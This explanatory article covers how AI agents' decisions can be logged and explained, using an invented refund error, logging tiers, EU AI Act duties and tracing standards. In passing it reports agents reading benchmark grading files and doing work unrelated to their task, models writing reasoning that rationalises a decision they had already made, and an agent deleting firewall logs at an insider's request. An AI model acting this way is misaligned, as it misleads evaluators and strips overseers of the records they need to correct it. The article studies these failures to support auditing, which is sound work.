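# Recording and explaining the decisions of AI agents

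## How an agent reaches a decision and what a record can show

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a web search or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot that only answers messages, an agent can look up an order, read a policy and send money, often without anyone checking the steps in between. A run (also called a "trajectory" in research papers) is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to last output, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Engineers keep traces mainly to find faults. Auditors and customers also want an explanation of why the agent acted as it did, and a trace may not contain one.

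### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats as it works. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. For Codex, this includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. The model receives this text as tokens, which are integers that index into its vocabulary, and generates new tokens by sampling, so its output depends partly on chance. The output may begin with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Next comes either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list some files. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, appends the result to the context and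 calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

A step consists of one model call, the tool call it makes, and the result that comes back. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same structure in GitHub's command-line agent, where each pass is exactly one model call and the model receives the full conversation history every time. This makes record-keeping easier because, in principle, the model's whole input at each step is text that the software has just sent and could also save.

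A model's context can hold only a limited amount of text. When a long run approaches the limit, the software compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models) that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, and in Anthropic's toolkit only the sub-agent's final response enters the main agent's context.

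### A refund paid in error

Consider an invented example, a refund agent at an online shop. Its run has five steps.

1. The agent reads a customer's refund request.
2. It finds the order: $180, delivered 45 days ago.
3. It searches the shop's policy store without filtering for current documents. The search returns version 3 of the returns policy, which allows 60 days, and version 4, which allows 30. Version 4 is in force and version 3 is superseded, but the results show no dates.
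4. It writes "the order is within the return window" and issues the refund.
5. It tells the customer.

The shop paid $180 under a policy it had withdrawn, even though every tool worked and no error message appeared. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) treats this kind of silent failure as a central difficulty with agents. According to the paper, a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can carry on after an early bad decision and show the consequences only many steps later.

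### What a trace can answer

An engineer who opens the trace of this run may want to know what happened, what information the model had, or why it chose as it did. "Explain the refund" could mean any of these, and a trace is more useful for some than for others.

What happened is the easiest thing to establish. Huo and colleagues describe a trace in which each step holds the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action actually carried out and the resulting observation. Such a trace can show that the agent made a payment of $180 at step 4, after a policy search at step 3. However, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that a trace's smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a helper script that reads private keys and uploads them, the trace shows the command but not the files or the destination. Their system records what the agent and its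 subprocesses do at the boundary with the operating system. They tested it on 77 tasks, with three runs of each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the outcome tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the benchmark's grading files in 7%. A log can therefore show what happened, provided that it records activity at the right level.

To find out what information the model had, the engineer needs the request sent to the model, which may differ from the conversation the user sees. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) traces how a piece of information entered a later request, dropped out of it or changed on the way, and links each change to the code that builds the request. In the refund run, checking the request reveals a fault. The context at step 4 did not include the date version 4 took effect, although the policy store may well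 hold it.

Even a saved request can contain parts that an engineer cannot read. Codex, for example, receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block, and sends both back to the model in the next call.

At step 4 the context contained a 60-day rule and a 30-day rule, and the agent acted as though the 60-day rule applied. The trace fits several explanations of why the agent paid. The model may simply have taken version 3 as the policy, or it may have detected the conflict and resolved it in the customer's favour. It is also possible that neither document mattered much and that something in the wording of the request or the standing instructions led the model to pay. The sentence the agent wrote does not name a version, and even if it did, that would be more model output that needed checking.

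*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and connect the parts of a run, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what evidence supports it, and notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, version 3 may have caused the refund, but it does not support the refund because it was no longer in force. An auditor can establish the lack of support by comparing the payment with the policy documents, but establishing the cause requires some way of finding out what happened in the model.

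### Why the execution path is not the reason

Suppose the shop had used a conventional program instead. Somewhere in it a line would compare two numbers:

`if days_since_delivery <= return_window: issue_refund()`

When this program pays out wrongly, the engineer can explain the payment by looking up the two values, 45 and 60, and seeing which branch the program took. The engineer may also need to know how 60 got into the variable, and can find that out by reading more code of the same kind. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* (tianpan.co) says that in conventional software "the execution path and the justification are the same object."

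The software around an agent's model is also ordinary code, so ordinary debugging methods work on it up to a point. *AgentStepper* (2026) adapts breakpoints and stepwise execution to coding agents, treating understanding an agent's behaviour as the counterpart of following control flow and data flow in a program. An engineer could use such a tool to halt the refund agent just before step 4 and read its context. But the engineer could not step through the model call itself, where a very large number of arithmetic operations produce the next token from the text, and none of them is a branch labelled "version 3 applies". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) makes the same observation about the choice to use a tool at all, which is visible only from outside, once the tool call appears in the logs.

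Researchers with access to a model's internals can go further, and an experiment by Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, gives an idea of the effort involved. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. Asked to *write* a function, the model called a tool; asked to *discuss* it, the model replied in text. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast. For 300 of them they took the model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt, and averaged the difference:

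μ = average over pairs of [h(execution verb) − h(analysis verb)]

Here h stands for the activations under each version of the request. Adding μ to the activations for held-out "discuss"-type requests produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from those for "write"-type requests stopped every call. The effect was weaker in much longer runs from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In those runs, adding μ turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, while a random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

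They found that most of the tendency to call tools came from the format template, the boilerplate that shows the model how to write a tool call. With only that template, the model was almost certain to call a tool however the request was worded. Someone reading the trace to find out why the model called a tool would probably start with the customer's request and skip the boilerplate.

This is strong evidence that the decision passes through an identifiable internal state, but the decision is only whether to call any tool, and the main experiments used a model with its reasoning mode switched off. It is harder to explain why a model acts on a 60-day rule when a 30-day rule appears beside it. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually cannot see the activations.

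A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached a decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two small open reasoning models, a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. The classifier scored above 0.90 in every setting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the model toward the opposite decision, it often wrote reasoning that supported the new choice. Reasoning text can still be useful evidence about a decision, but it is not as reliable a record as the branch in the refund program.

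### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people affected by an agent's decision ask why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. They need a rationale they can follow, whereas a developer repairing the agent needs to understand how it works. A rationale can satisfy the people affected even if it completely misdescribes how the agent works.

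Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

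In the refund run, the explanation "the order is within the return window" sounds plausible, but it is faithful only if something like a comparison of 45 days with 60 led to the payment. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If the model relied on version 3, "I applied the 60-day policy" would faithfully explain a wrong decision and would be very useful to the engineer.

A convincing explanation may be unfaithful, so asking people how good it sounds does not show whether it reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from the assessment of faithfulness. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They are equally wary of usefulness as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would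 make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input. Six years later, how to measure faithfulness is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

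Some work on agents uses "faithful" in a more modest sense. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) generate explanations from the trace alone and aim to make them faithful to that trace. They split the task into requirements, then check whether the agent behaves as if it had met each one and whether anything in the trace supports that. They keep the agent's own text separate from tool results. For one agent design, their reports matched a human annotator's on 90% of requirements on average, compared with 8% when a model filled in the same report in a single attempt. The comparison covered only about a dozen runs.

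In the refund example, the order must fall within the return window in force. The agent behaves as if it does, but no tool result establishes this. The agent does assert it at step 4, and the scheme could count that sentence as internal evidence. The requirement would then be labelled "self grounded", which the framework classes as agreement between behaviour and evidence. An auditor would have to notice that the only support for the payment was the agent's word. Even an accurate report of this kind does not show what in the model produced the choice.

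### The accountability problem

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom addressed these difficulties in joint guidance in May 2026. According to the section on accountability in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the architecture of an agent system can obscure what caused a particular action. Decision-making can be opaque, and the logs may not help because long chains of reasoning and large contexts make them bulky, and much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured. Tools may also act outside the boundary that the operator monitors. The agencies' recommendations include comprehensive logging by default.

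The agencies are particularly concerned about delegation. Agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents in ways that operators do not always see. In the agencies' scenario, several agents share responsibility for approving payments or updating records, and the outcome is wrong. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each made part of the decision, and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can readily tell which component or design choice was at fault. The refund decision would be similarly harder to trace if a sub-agent ran the policy search and reported only "the return window is 60 days". Version 4 would then be missing from the main agent's context, and the decision would look sensible to an engineer who had only that agent's trace.

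The guidance adds that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of chance in the model, differences in context or changes in the environment. Experiments can separate these causes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs must come from the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) runs each of 20 questions five times and counts the distinct sequences of actions. With the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the sampling) at 0.7, the average ranged from 1.6 sequences per question for GPT-5 to 3.3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

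Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always eliminate it. At that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a single sequence per question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 runs of coding agents, also reports variation at temperature zero. One agent solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of its tasks across runs of the benchmark with identical settings. The models in these two studies are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

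Rerunning the refund agent is therefore a poor substitute for having recorded the original run. The agent may well refuse the refund the second time, which would show that it can refuse on this input but not why it paid the first time. The shop may also have changed the policy store, the instructions or the model by then.

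## Deciding how much to record

Rerunning an agent does not recover the original run, so a company has to decide in advance what to record. If it records too little, an investigator may be unable to answer the question that matters. A full record costs money and means storing a lot of customers' personal data. The right amount depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and who may later ask about it.

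### Four levels of record

*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* gives financial firms one way to decide how much to record. It is control MI-21 in an AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation that supports open-source software and shared standards in the financial industry. The control has four tiers, numbered 0 to 3. A firm picks a tier for each use of an agent and sets out its risk analysis in an architecture decision record, a short document that explains a design choice.

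At Tier 0, "zero data retention", the firm keeps only basic security events such as sign-ins and refused permissions. In the refund case, such a log might show that the agent's account had connected to the payment service, but nobody could find out afterwards which policy the agent had read. FINOS recommends this tier for low-stakes work that people check anyway, such as software development with code review, and for cases where a data leak would do more harm than an audit trail would do good. Storage costs almost nothing, but reviewers have to catch each mistake when it happens because no one will be able to reconstruct it later.

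Tier 1 lets an investigator reconstruct the flow of a run. The firm logs prompts, data sources, timestamps, tool calls and outcomes in enough detail to reproduce a problem in a test environment, though a rerun may still go differently. FINOS says the aim is to establish what happened without having to explain why. It considers this enough for development, testing and moderate-stakes applications that have some other form of oversight. The privacy risk rises sharply at this tier because customers' messages now go into the log.

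At Tier 2 the agent also writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool, and the firm logs that text. FINOS adds plain-language explanations and, where feasible, a confidence score and the alternatives the agent considered. It recommends the tier for customer-facing decisions, regulated activities that require an explanation and production systems that significantly affect the business. An investigator can read the reason the agent gave before it acted and compare it with the documents, but that may not have been the real reason.

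The extra text makes each step slower and more expensive. It may also change what the agent does, since the reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its tool call. A firm that moves an existing agent to Tier 2 should therefore test the agent again.

Tier 3 is for high-risk financial transactions, safety-critical applications and fully autonomous systems. The firm records the full context of each decision, including the customer's circumstances, the business rules and the timing, and monitors the agent for anomalies as it runs. FINOS also asks the firm to document the agent's "logical flow and decision trees". A language model has no readable decision tree, so the firm would have to build one from the model's own text, and it would be no more reliable than that text. Some providers hide part of their models' reasoning. According to FINOS, a firm that uses one of these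 models cannot fully reach Tier 3, however much it spends, and should say so in its decision record.

Another Tier 3 requirement is that an outsider should be able to detect changes to the log. A common technique is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short digest, and even a small change to the text gives a different digest. Each entry in the log gets a digest that also depends on the previous one:

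dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone alters the third record, the third digest and all later ones no longer match. An operator with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so FINOS suggests storing digests in an append-only log outside the operator's control. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has changed the record since the operator published the digest. The check does not detect an entry that was false or incomplete when the software wrote it.

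### A tier for the refund agent

Tier 0 is unsuitable for the refund agent because no employee reviews a refund before the money goes out. Tier 1 would have been enough to find the fault in the example, because a log of the prompts would show the two undated policies, and an engineer could fix the search from that evidence alone. Tier 2 would add the sentence "the order is within the return window", which contributes very little.

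Tier 2 is still the better choice. The agent makes decisions about customers, and a customer whose refund it refuses will want to know why. The shop can also make the required reasoning more specific by having the agent name the policy version it is applying, and the date that version took effect, before it calls the refund tool. Without a date in its context, the agent would have had to leave the field blank or make one up. In either case, ordinary code could have checked the entry against the policy store and stopped the payment.

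That check uses one element of Tier 3, the record of which rules applied at the time. The rest of Tier 3 is hard to justify for a $180 payment, even though the agent is arguably a "fully autonomous system" in FINOS's sense. The shop can limit its losses more cheaply by capping the amount the agent may pay and sending larger claims to an employee. Tier 3 would be easier to justify if the agent could also close accounts or approve refunds of several thousand dollars.

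### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six cyber security agencies, is more cautious than FINOS. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the work that Tier 3 is meant for. It also calls for logging by default, which leaves little room for Tier 0.

The agencies recommend keeping one unified audit log of all exchanges between agents, and a readable record of what each tool returned. If a sub-agent had run the policy search, these records together would show that it had found version 4 and not passed it on. The agencies also recommend that agents cite the sources of key parts of a response. A citation of "returns policy, version 3" beside the agent's claim would have let a reviewer spot the mistake without opening the rest of the trace.

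The agencies also consider how a log can mislead. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and inherits the agent's permission to approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity. In another, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete audit records.

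All of this is advice, but the Australian Government has set a requirement for its own departments. Under criterion AGT.1.3 of the agentic AI addendum to its technical standard, departments must explain the decision-making processes of their agentic systems. One method the addendum lists is to document the reasoning with chain of thought, including prompts that tell the model to "think step-by-step". This method is only a suggestion, so a department could meet the criterion in another way if it doubted that the model's written reasoning was faithful.

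Where reasoning text would expose personal or sensitive information, the same criterion suggests keeping an auditable record of the decision instead. For the refund agent, such a record might contain the order date, the policy version and the outcome, but not the customer's message, so it would also omit anything in the message that swayed the model.

### Duties to log and duties to explain

The EU's AI Act treats logging and explanation as separate duties. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and overseeing its operation. The article does not require systems to record reasons. Even the minimum content it specifies for certain biometric identification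 systems consists of facts about events, such as when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the result.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers that use a system from the Act's Annex III list to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people about its use.

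Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from the Annex III list, excluding systems for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the added value of Article 86 is questionable if the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains a right to explanation, but that it can still be useful.

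The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gives the practical reason for such a right: people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A log of events rarely provides that explanation by itself. Someone refused a bank loan could receive a complete list of tool calls and still not know which fact about them affected the decision. A deployer could also give a clear explanation without having kept a log. Article 86 contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so without a log the customer or a court would have little to check it against.

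FINOS interprets the logging duty in Article 12 more strictly than the wording seems to require. It says that Tier 3 satisfies the article and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for Annex III systems. Tier 1 logs probably fall short because they lack the information that FINOS lists for monitoring, such as violated guardrails, human interventions and signs of performance drift. The lack of reasoning can hardly be the problem, since the article does not mention reasoning. A firm could add the monitoring information to a Tier 1 log without having the model write more text. So a model with hidden reasoning could also meet Article 12, even though it cannot reach FINOS's Tier 3.

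The high-risk duties in Articles 12 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and official guidance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems already in use before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

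The EU has postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists the right to explanation as applying from 2 August 2026. It is less clear how useful the right will be before December 2027, because the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk.

The refund agent probably falls outside all three articles. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and an ordinary shop refund does not obviously belong to any of them. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, minimal-risk systems have no obligations under the Act, although a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI. An agent that judged whether customers could afford to pay in instalments would be treated differently, because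 Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The shop would need event logs for that agent by December 2027 and would have to be able to explain a refusal to the customer.

### The case against recording everything

Data protection law applies to the refund agent's log whatever the AI Act requires. The context contains the customer's name, address and order history, and anything the customer wrote, which may include an illness or bereavement that led to the return. It may also contain the shop's secrets. The joint agencies note that agentic systems hold API keys (the credentials that programs use to reach other services), prompts and internal data, and that keeping these together attracts attackers. A log that copies every prompt and tool call gives attackers a second place to steal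 this information from.

Redaction removes such material before the software stores it. Redacting keys and card numbers is an easy decision, because an investigator needs to know which account the agent used but not its password. Removing a customer's words loses more useful information. If the log contains only "[customer message removed]", nobody can test whether the wording of the request led the model to pay. Replacing names with consistent placeholders preserves more of the record, but an engineer who reruns the step then gives the model a different input from the one it received.

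The shop could instead store the full text and restrict who can read it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a practical guide to the AI Act's logging rules, advises providers to define who can access logs and under what conditions. For the refund agent, engineers might work from redacted traces and ask a data protection officer to release the original when the wording matters. This preserves the evidence, but it slows investigations, and a thief or a careless administrator could still expose the sensitive text. It also makes outside scrutiny harder, because a customer who disputes a decision has to rely on the shop to produce the relevant log entries. A hash chain can show that the shop has not altered those entries, but an outsider who sees only them cannot tell whether the shop left out something important.

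Deleting records on a schedule limits the damage from a leak. The Australian addendum recommends that departments set retention periods and rules for purging what an agent remembers, but also that they capture the prompts, inputs and outputs needed for record-keeping throughout the workflow. These aims conflict. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but that baseline does not settle how long a company should keep any particular field. The shop might delete customers' messages after six months and keep the order number, policy version and payment for several years. If an auditor questioned the refund after a year, the shop could still show that the agent had applied version 3, but not what else had been in the context.

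Deletion also complicates a hash chain, because an auditor needs the original text to recompute its digest. One solution is to build the chain from a separate digest of each record:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(recordᵢ))

The shop can then delete the text of a record and keep H(recordᵢ), so the auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. The auditor can also confirm that a record once existed at that point, but cannot read it.

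Providers charge for the tokens a model generates whether or not anyone stores them, so discarding the reasoning afterwards saves only storage. FINOS warns that detailed reasoning raises token costs significantly, though it gives no figures. To reduce these costs, the shop has to ask for less reasoning in the first place, for example by requiring a written justification before a payment but not before a search. That seems sensible for the refund agent, but in this case the log would contain no stated reason for the unfiltered search at step 3, where the fault began.

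Large logs are also hard to read. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging and advise reviewers to look first at high-risk incidents, including those where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused to approve an action. Many companies will want to go further and sample, keeping every trace of a high-stakes action and only a fraction of the rest. This works well for dramatic failures, but the refund would have been near the bottom of any list ranked by risk because it was small, triggered no guardrail and produced no error message.

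A random sample can miss a repeated error. Suppose the shop keeps the full trace of every refund above $500 and a random 2% of the others, and that the agent has paid 50 smaller refunds under the superseded policy. The chance that the shop kept none of those 50 traces is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it kept at least one, an engineer could find the fault and search the payment records for other refunds on orders delivered between 31 and 60 days earlier. That search depends on a brief record of every run, which costs much less to store than the full traces.

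Storing every trace and reading only a sample is less risky than storing only a sample, because reviewers can go back to an unread trace only if the shop has kept it. The shop could therefore keep every full trace for a limited time and thin them out afterwards. That period should last at least until the shop's next refund audit. It shouldn't depend on how quickly customers complain, because someone who receives $180 in error is unlikely to report it.

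## Recording each step so that a run can be reconstructed

Keeping every full trace for a limited time is useful only if the trace shows what the model received and did. Most monitoring tools are designed to find slow or failing services, and their default settings often leave out the text needed to investigate the refund.

### Spans and traces

Tracing systems build a trace from spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a database query. It has a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also carries the identifier of the span that started it, its parent, and a trace identifier that every span in the run shares. The parent links arrange the spans in a tree. Part of the tree for the refund run might look like this, with times in seconds from the start:

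```
invoke_agent refund-agent                  0.0 – 12.3
    ...
    chat                       (step 3)    4.1 –  5.6
    execute_tool search_policy (step 3)    5.6 –  6.0
        retrieval policy-store             5.7 –  5.9
    chat                       (step 4)    6.0 –  8.9
    execute_tool issue_refund  (step 4)    8.9 –  9.7
    ...
```

Each step here has a span for the model call ("chat") and another for the tool call, so the shop adds a step number to link them.

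The shared identifier is most useful when some of the work runs outside the main program. Suppose a sub-agent runs the policy search and its software starts a new trace. An engineer looking at the refund would find only the reply "the return window is 60 days", and would have to work out which of thousands of traces it came from. If the main agent passes its trace and span identifiers with the request, the sub-agent's spans appear under the call that started them, and the engineer can see that the search also found version 4.

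Tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to agents, need the same treatment. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes conventions for MCP that define spans for both the agent's side and the server's side. The two sides exchange the identifiers using W3C Trace Context, an existing web standard. A server that ignores the identifiers leaves a gap in the tree. A payment company probably won't share its internal spans with a shop, so the shop should also record the payment reference, which appears in both companies' logs.

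### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI name the operations and fields in an agent's trace so that different vendors' tools can read it. The conventions are still unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A team that uses the conventions should store their version number with each trace, because a search for the new field name will miss older traces.

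In the version published before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires two fields on every model call, the type of operation and the provider. It requires others, such as the requested model and the type of any error, when they apply. It only recommends recording the temperature, the token counts and the name of the model that responded.

The fields that contain the text are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless someone switches them on. They include the instructions, the input and output messages, the tool definitions, the arguments and result of each tool call, and the query and documents of each search. A default trace of the refund run would show that the agent called `issue_refund` and that no error occurred, but not the order, the amount or either version of the policy.

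OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often sensitive and expensive to store. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. Engineers can then see timings and errors without being able to read customers' messages.

Separate storage also avoids problems with size limits. A long context may exceed a monitoring system's limit for one field, and the conventions allow software to truncate messages. In the refund run, the two policies were near the end of the context at step 4, so truncating it at a fixed length could have removed the relevant evidence.

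### What to record at each step

The record of a step needs enough detail for an engineer to rebuild the model's input and check what happened to its output.

| Field | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The exact request, in order | The software may have dropped or changed text that a user or tool supplied |
| Model | The name requested and the name returned | A general name may refer to a different model later |
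| Settings | Reasoning effort, output limit and any sampling settings | They affect what the model writes |
| Instructions and tool definitions | The version and digest of each | An engineer can find every run that used a faulty version |
| Model output | Text, tool call and reasoning in the form the provider returned | Later steps depend on it |
| Tool arguments | The values the tool received | The software may have changed what the model wrote |
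| Tool result | The raw response | The model may have received a shortened version |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do at that moment | Someone may change them later |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | An approval covers only what the person knew about |
| Errors and retries | Every attempt, including failures | A retry can repeat a payment |

The raw tool result would help explain the refund. The policy store may have returned version 4's effective date, and the search tool may have dropped it when formatting the results. Comparing the raw result with the context at step 4 would show whether this happened. If the log contained only the formatted results, the engineer might spend hours looking for a fault in the policy store when the search tool had dropped the date.

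The log should include every attempt at a step, even those that appear to have failed. Suppose the payment service pays the customer but its confirmation never arrives, so the software tries again. A log that keeps only the confirmed attempt shows one payment when there may have been two. Payment services commonly accept a unique key with each request so that they can detect repeats, and the log should include that key.

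OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls, searches and tool calls do not cover permissions, approvals or the version of the instructions. The shop has to add these itself. For step 4, the complete record might look like this, with shortened digests:

```
run                 r-0417, step 4
time                18 Nov 2026, 10:42:06.0 – 10:42:09.7 UTC
model requested     example-model
model returned      example-model-2026-09
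settings            medium effort, output limit 4,000 tokens
instructions        refund-prompt v12           5b0e…
tool definitions    refund-tools v7             c21a…
context             9,860 tokens                e83d…
  carried over      context of step 3           77f4…
  added             model output of step 3      0a9c…
  added             search results of step 3    d5b2…
                      returns policy v3: 60 days from delivery
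                      returns policy v4: 30 days from delivery
reasoning           encrypted block, no readable text
text written        "the order is within the return window"
tool call           issue_refund, order 58213, 180.00 USD
permissions         refunds up to 250.00 USD without approval
approval            none required
attempts            1, no errors, key k-58213-1
tool result         paid, reference P-99417
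previous record     41d7…
```

An engineer could find the immediate problem in a few minutes, because the two policies appear together without dates. The permissions entry also shows why no employee saw the refund before it went out.

### Storing the context

The model receives the conversation history again at every step. Suppose the context grows by 2,500 tokens a step over a run of 40 steps. The first request contains 2,500 tokens and the last contains 100,000. Storing every request whole takes

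2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,500 × 820 = 2,050,000 tokens.

Storing only what each step adds takes 2,500 × 40 = 100,000 tokens, about a twentieth of what it takes to store the full context at every step. For a run of *n* steps, storing the full context takes (*n* + 1)/2 times the space, so the difference matters more for long runs. It would take three times the space for the refund agent's five steps and about 100 times for a coding agent's 200 steps.

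OpenTelemetry's field for input messages contains the chat history sent to the model, so recording it for every model call produces the larger figure. To avoid this, the software can store each message or tool result once, under its own digest. The record of a step lists these digests in order, along with a digest of the complete request. To rebuild the context, an engineer fetches the pieces, joins them in the listed order and computes the digest of the result. If it matches the recorded digest of the request, the rebuilt request is, for all practical purposes, identical to the original; otherwise, something is missing or out of place.

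The software should compute this digest from the exact bytes it sends. Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order, which would produce different digests.

Storing pieces by digest also saves space across runs, because the agent's instructions and tool definitions rarely change. If they take up 6,000 tokens and the agent handles 10,000 refunds, storing them once takes 6,000 tokens instead of 60 million.

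Compaction complicates this scheme because it replaces earlier context instead of only adding to it. Suppose that after step 20 the software replaces 50,000 tokens of history with a summary of 2,000. With another 2,500 tokens of new material, the model receives 4,500 tokens at step 21. An engineer who added the new material to the original history would rebuild a context of 52,500 tokens that the model never received. If that history contained an instruction that the summary left out, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

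The digest of the complete request would reveal the mismatch but not the missing summary, so the software needs to store the summary as a new piece, note which messages it replaced and begin a new list of digests. An investigator can then compare the summary with the original messages. This takes only 2,000 extra tokens in the example. If a model wrote the summary, that model call should have its own span.

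Even an exact copy of the request may differ from what a hosted model receives. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that for some older Claude models, the interface removes reasoning from previous turns of a conversation. OpenAI also removes earlier reasoning in some cases, such as when the software switches to a different family of models. It reports the reason in a response field called `input_transformations`, which the shop should save with the step.

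### The reasoning text that providers return

The step 4 record contains an encrypted block where a reader might expect the model's reasoning. The application cannot read this block, but it can send it back to the provider so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Several leading providers now return something similar. As of late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not return the raw chain of thought from their hosted models. Google's *Gemini thinking* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, which covers the Grok models, also describe summaries and encrypted reasoning.

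| Provider and models | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None by default, summary on request | Included with each reasoning block |
| OpenAI, hosted reasoning models | None by default, summary on request for models that support it | Included by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | None by default, summary on request | Included with each reasoning step |
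| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Summary | Included in every response from its Responses interface |

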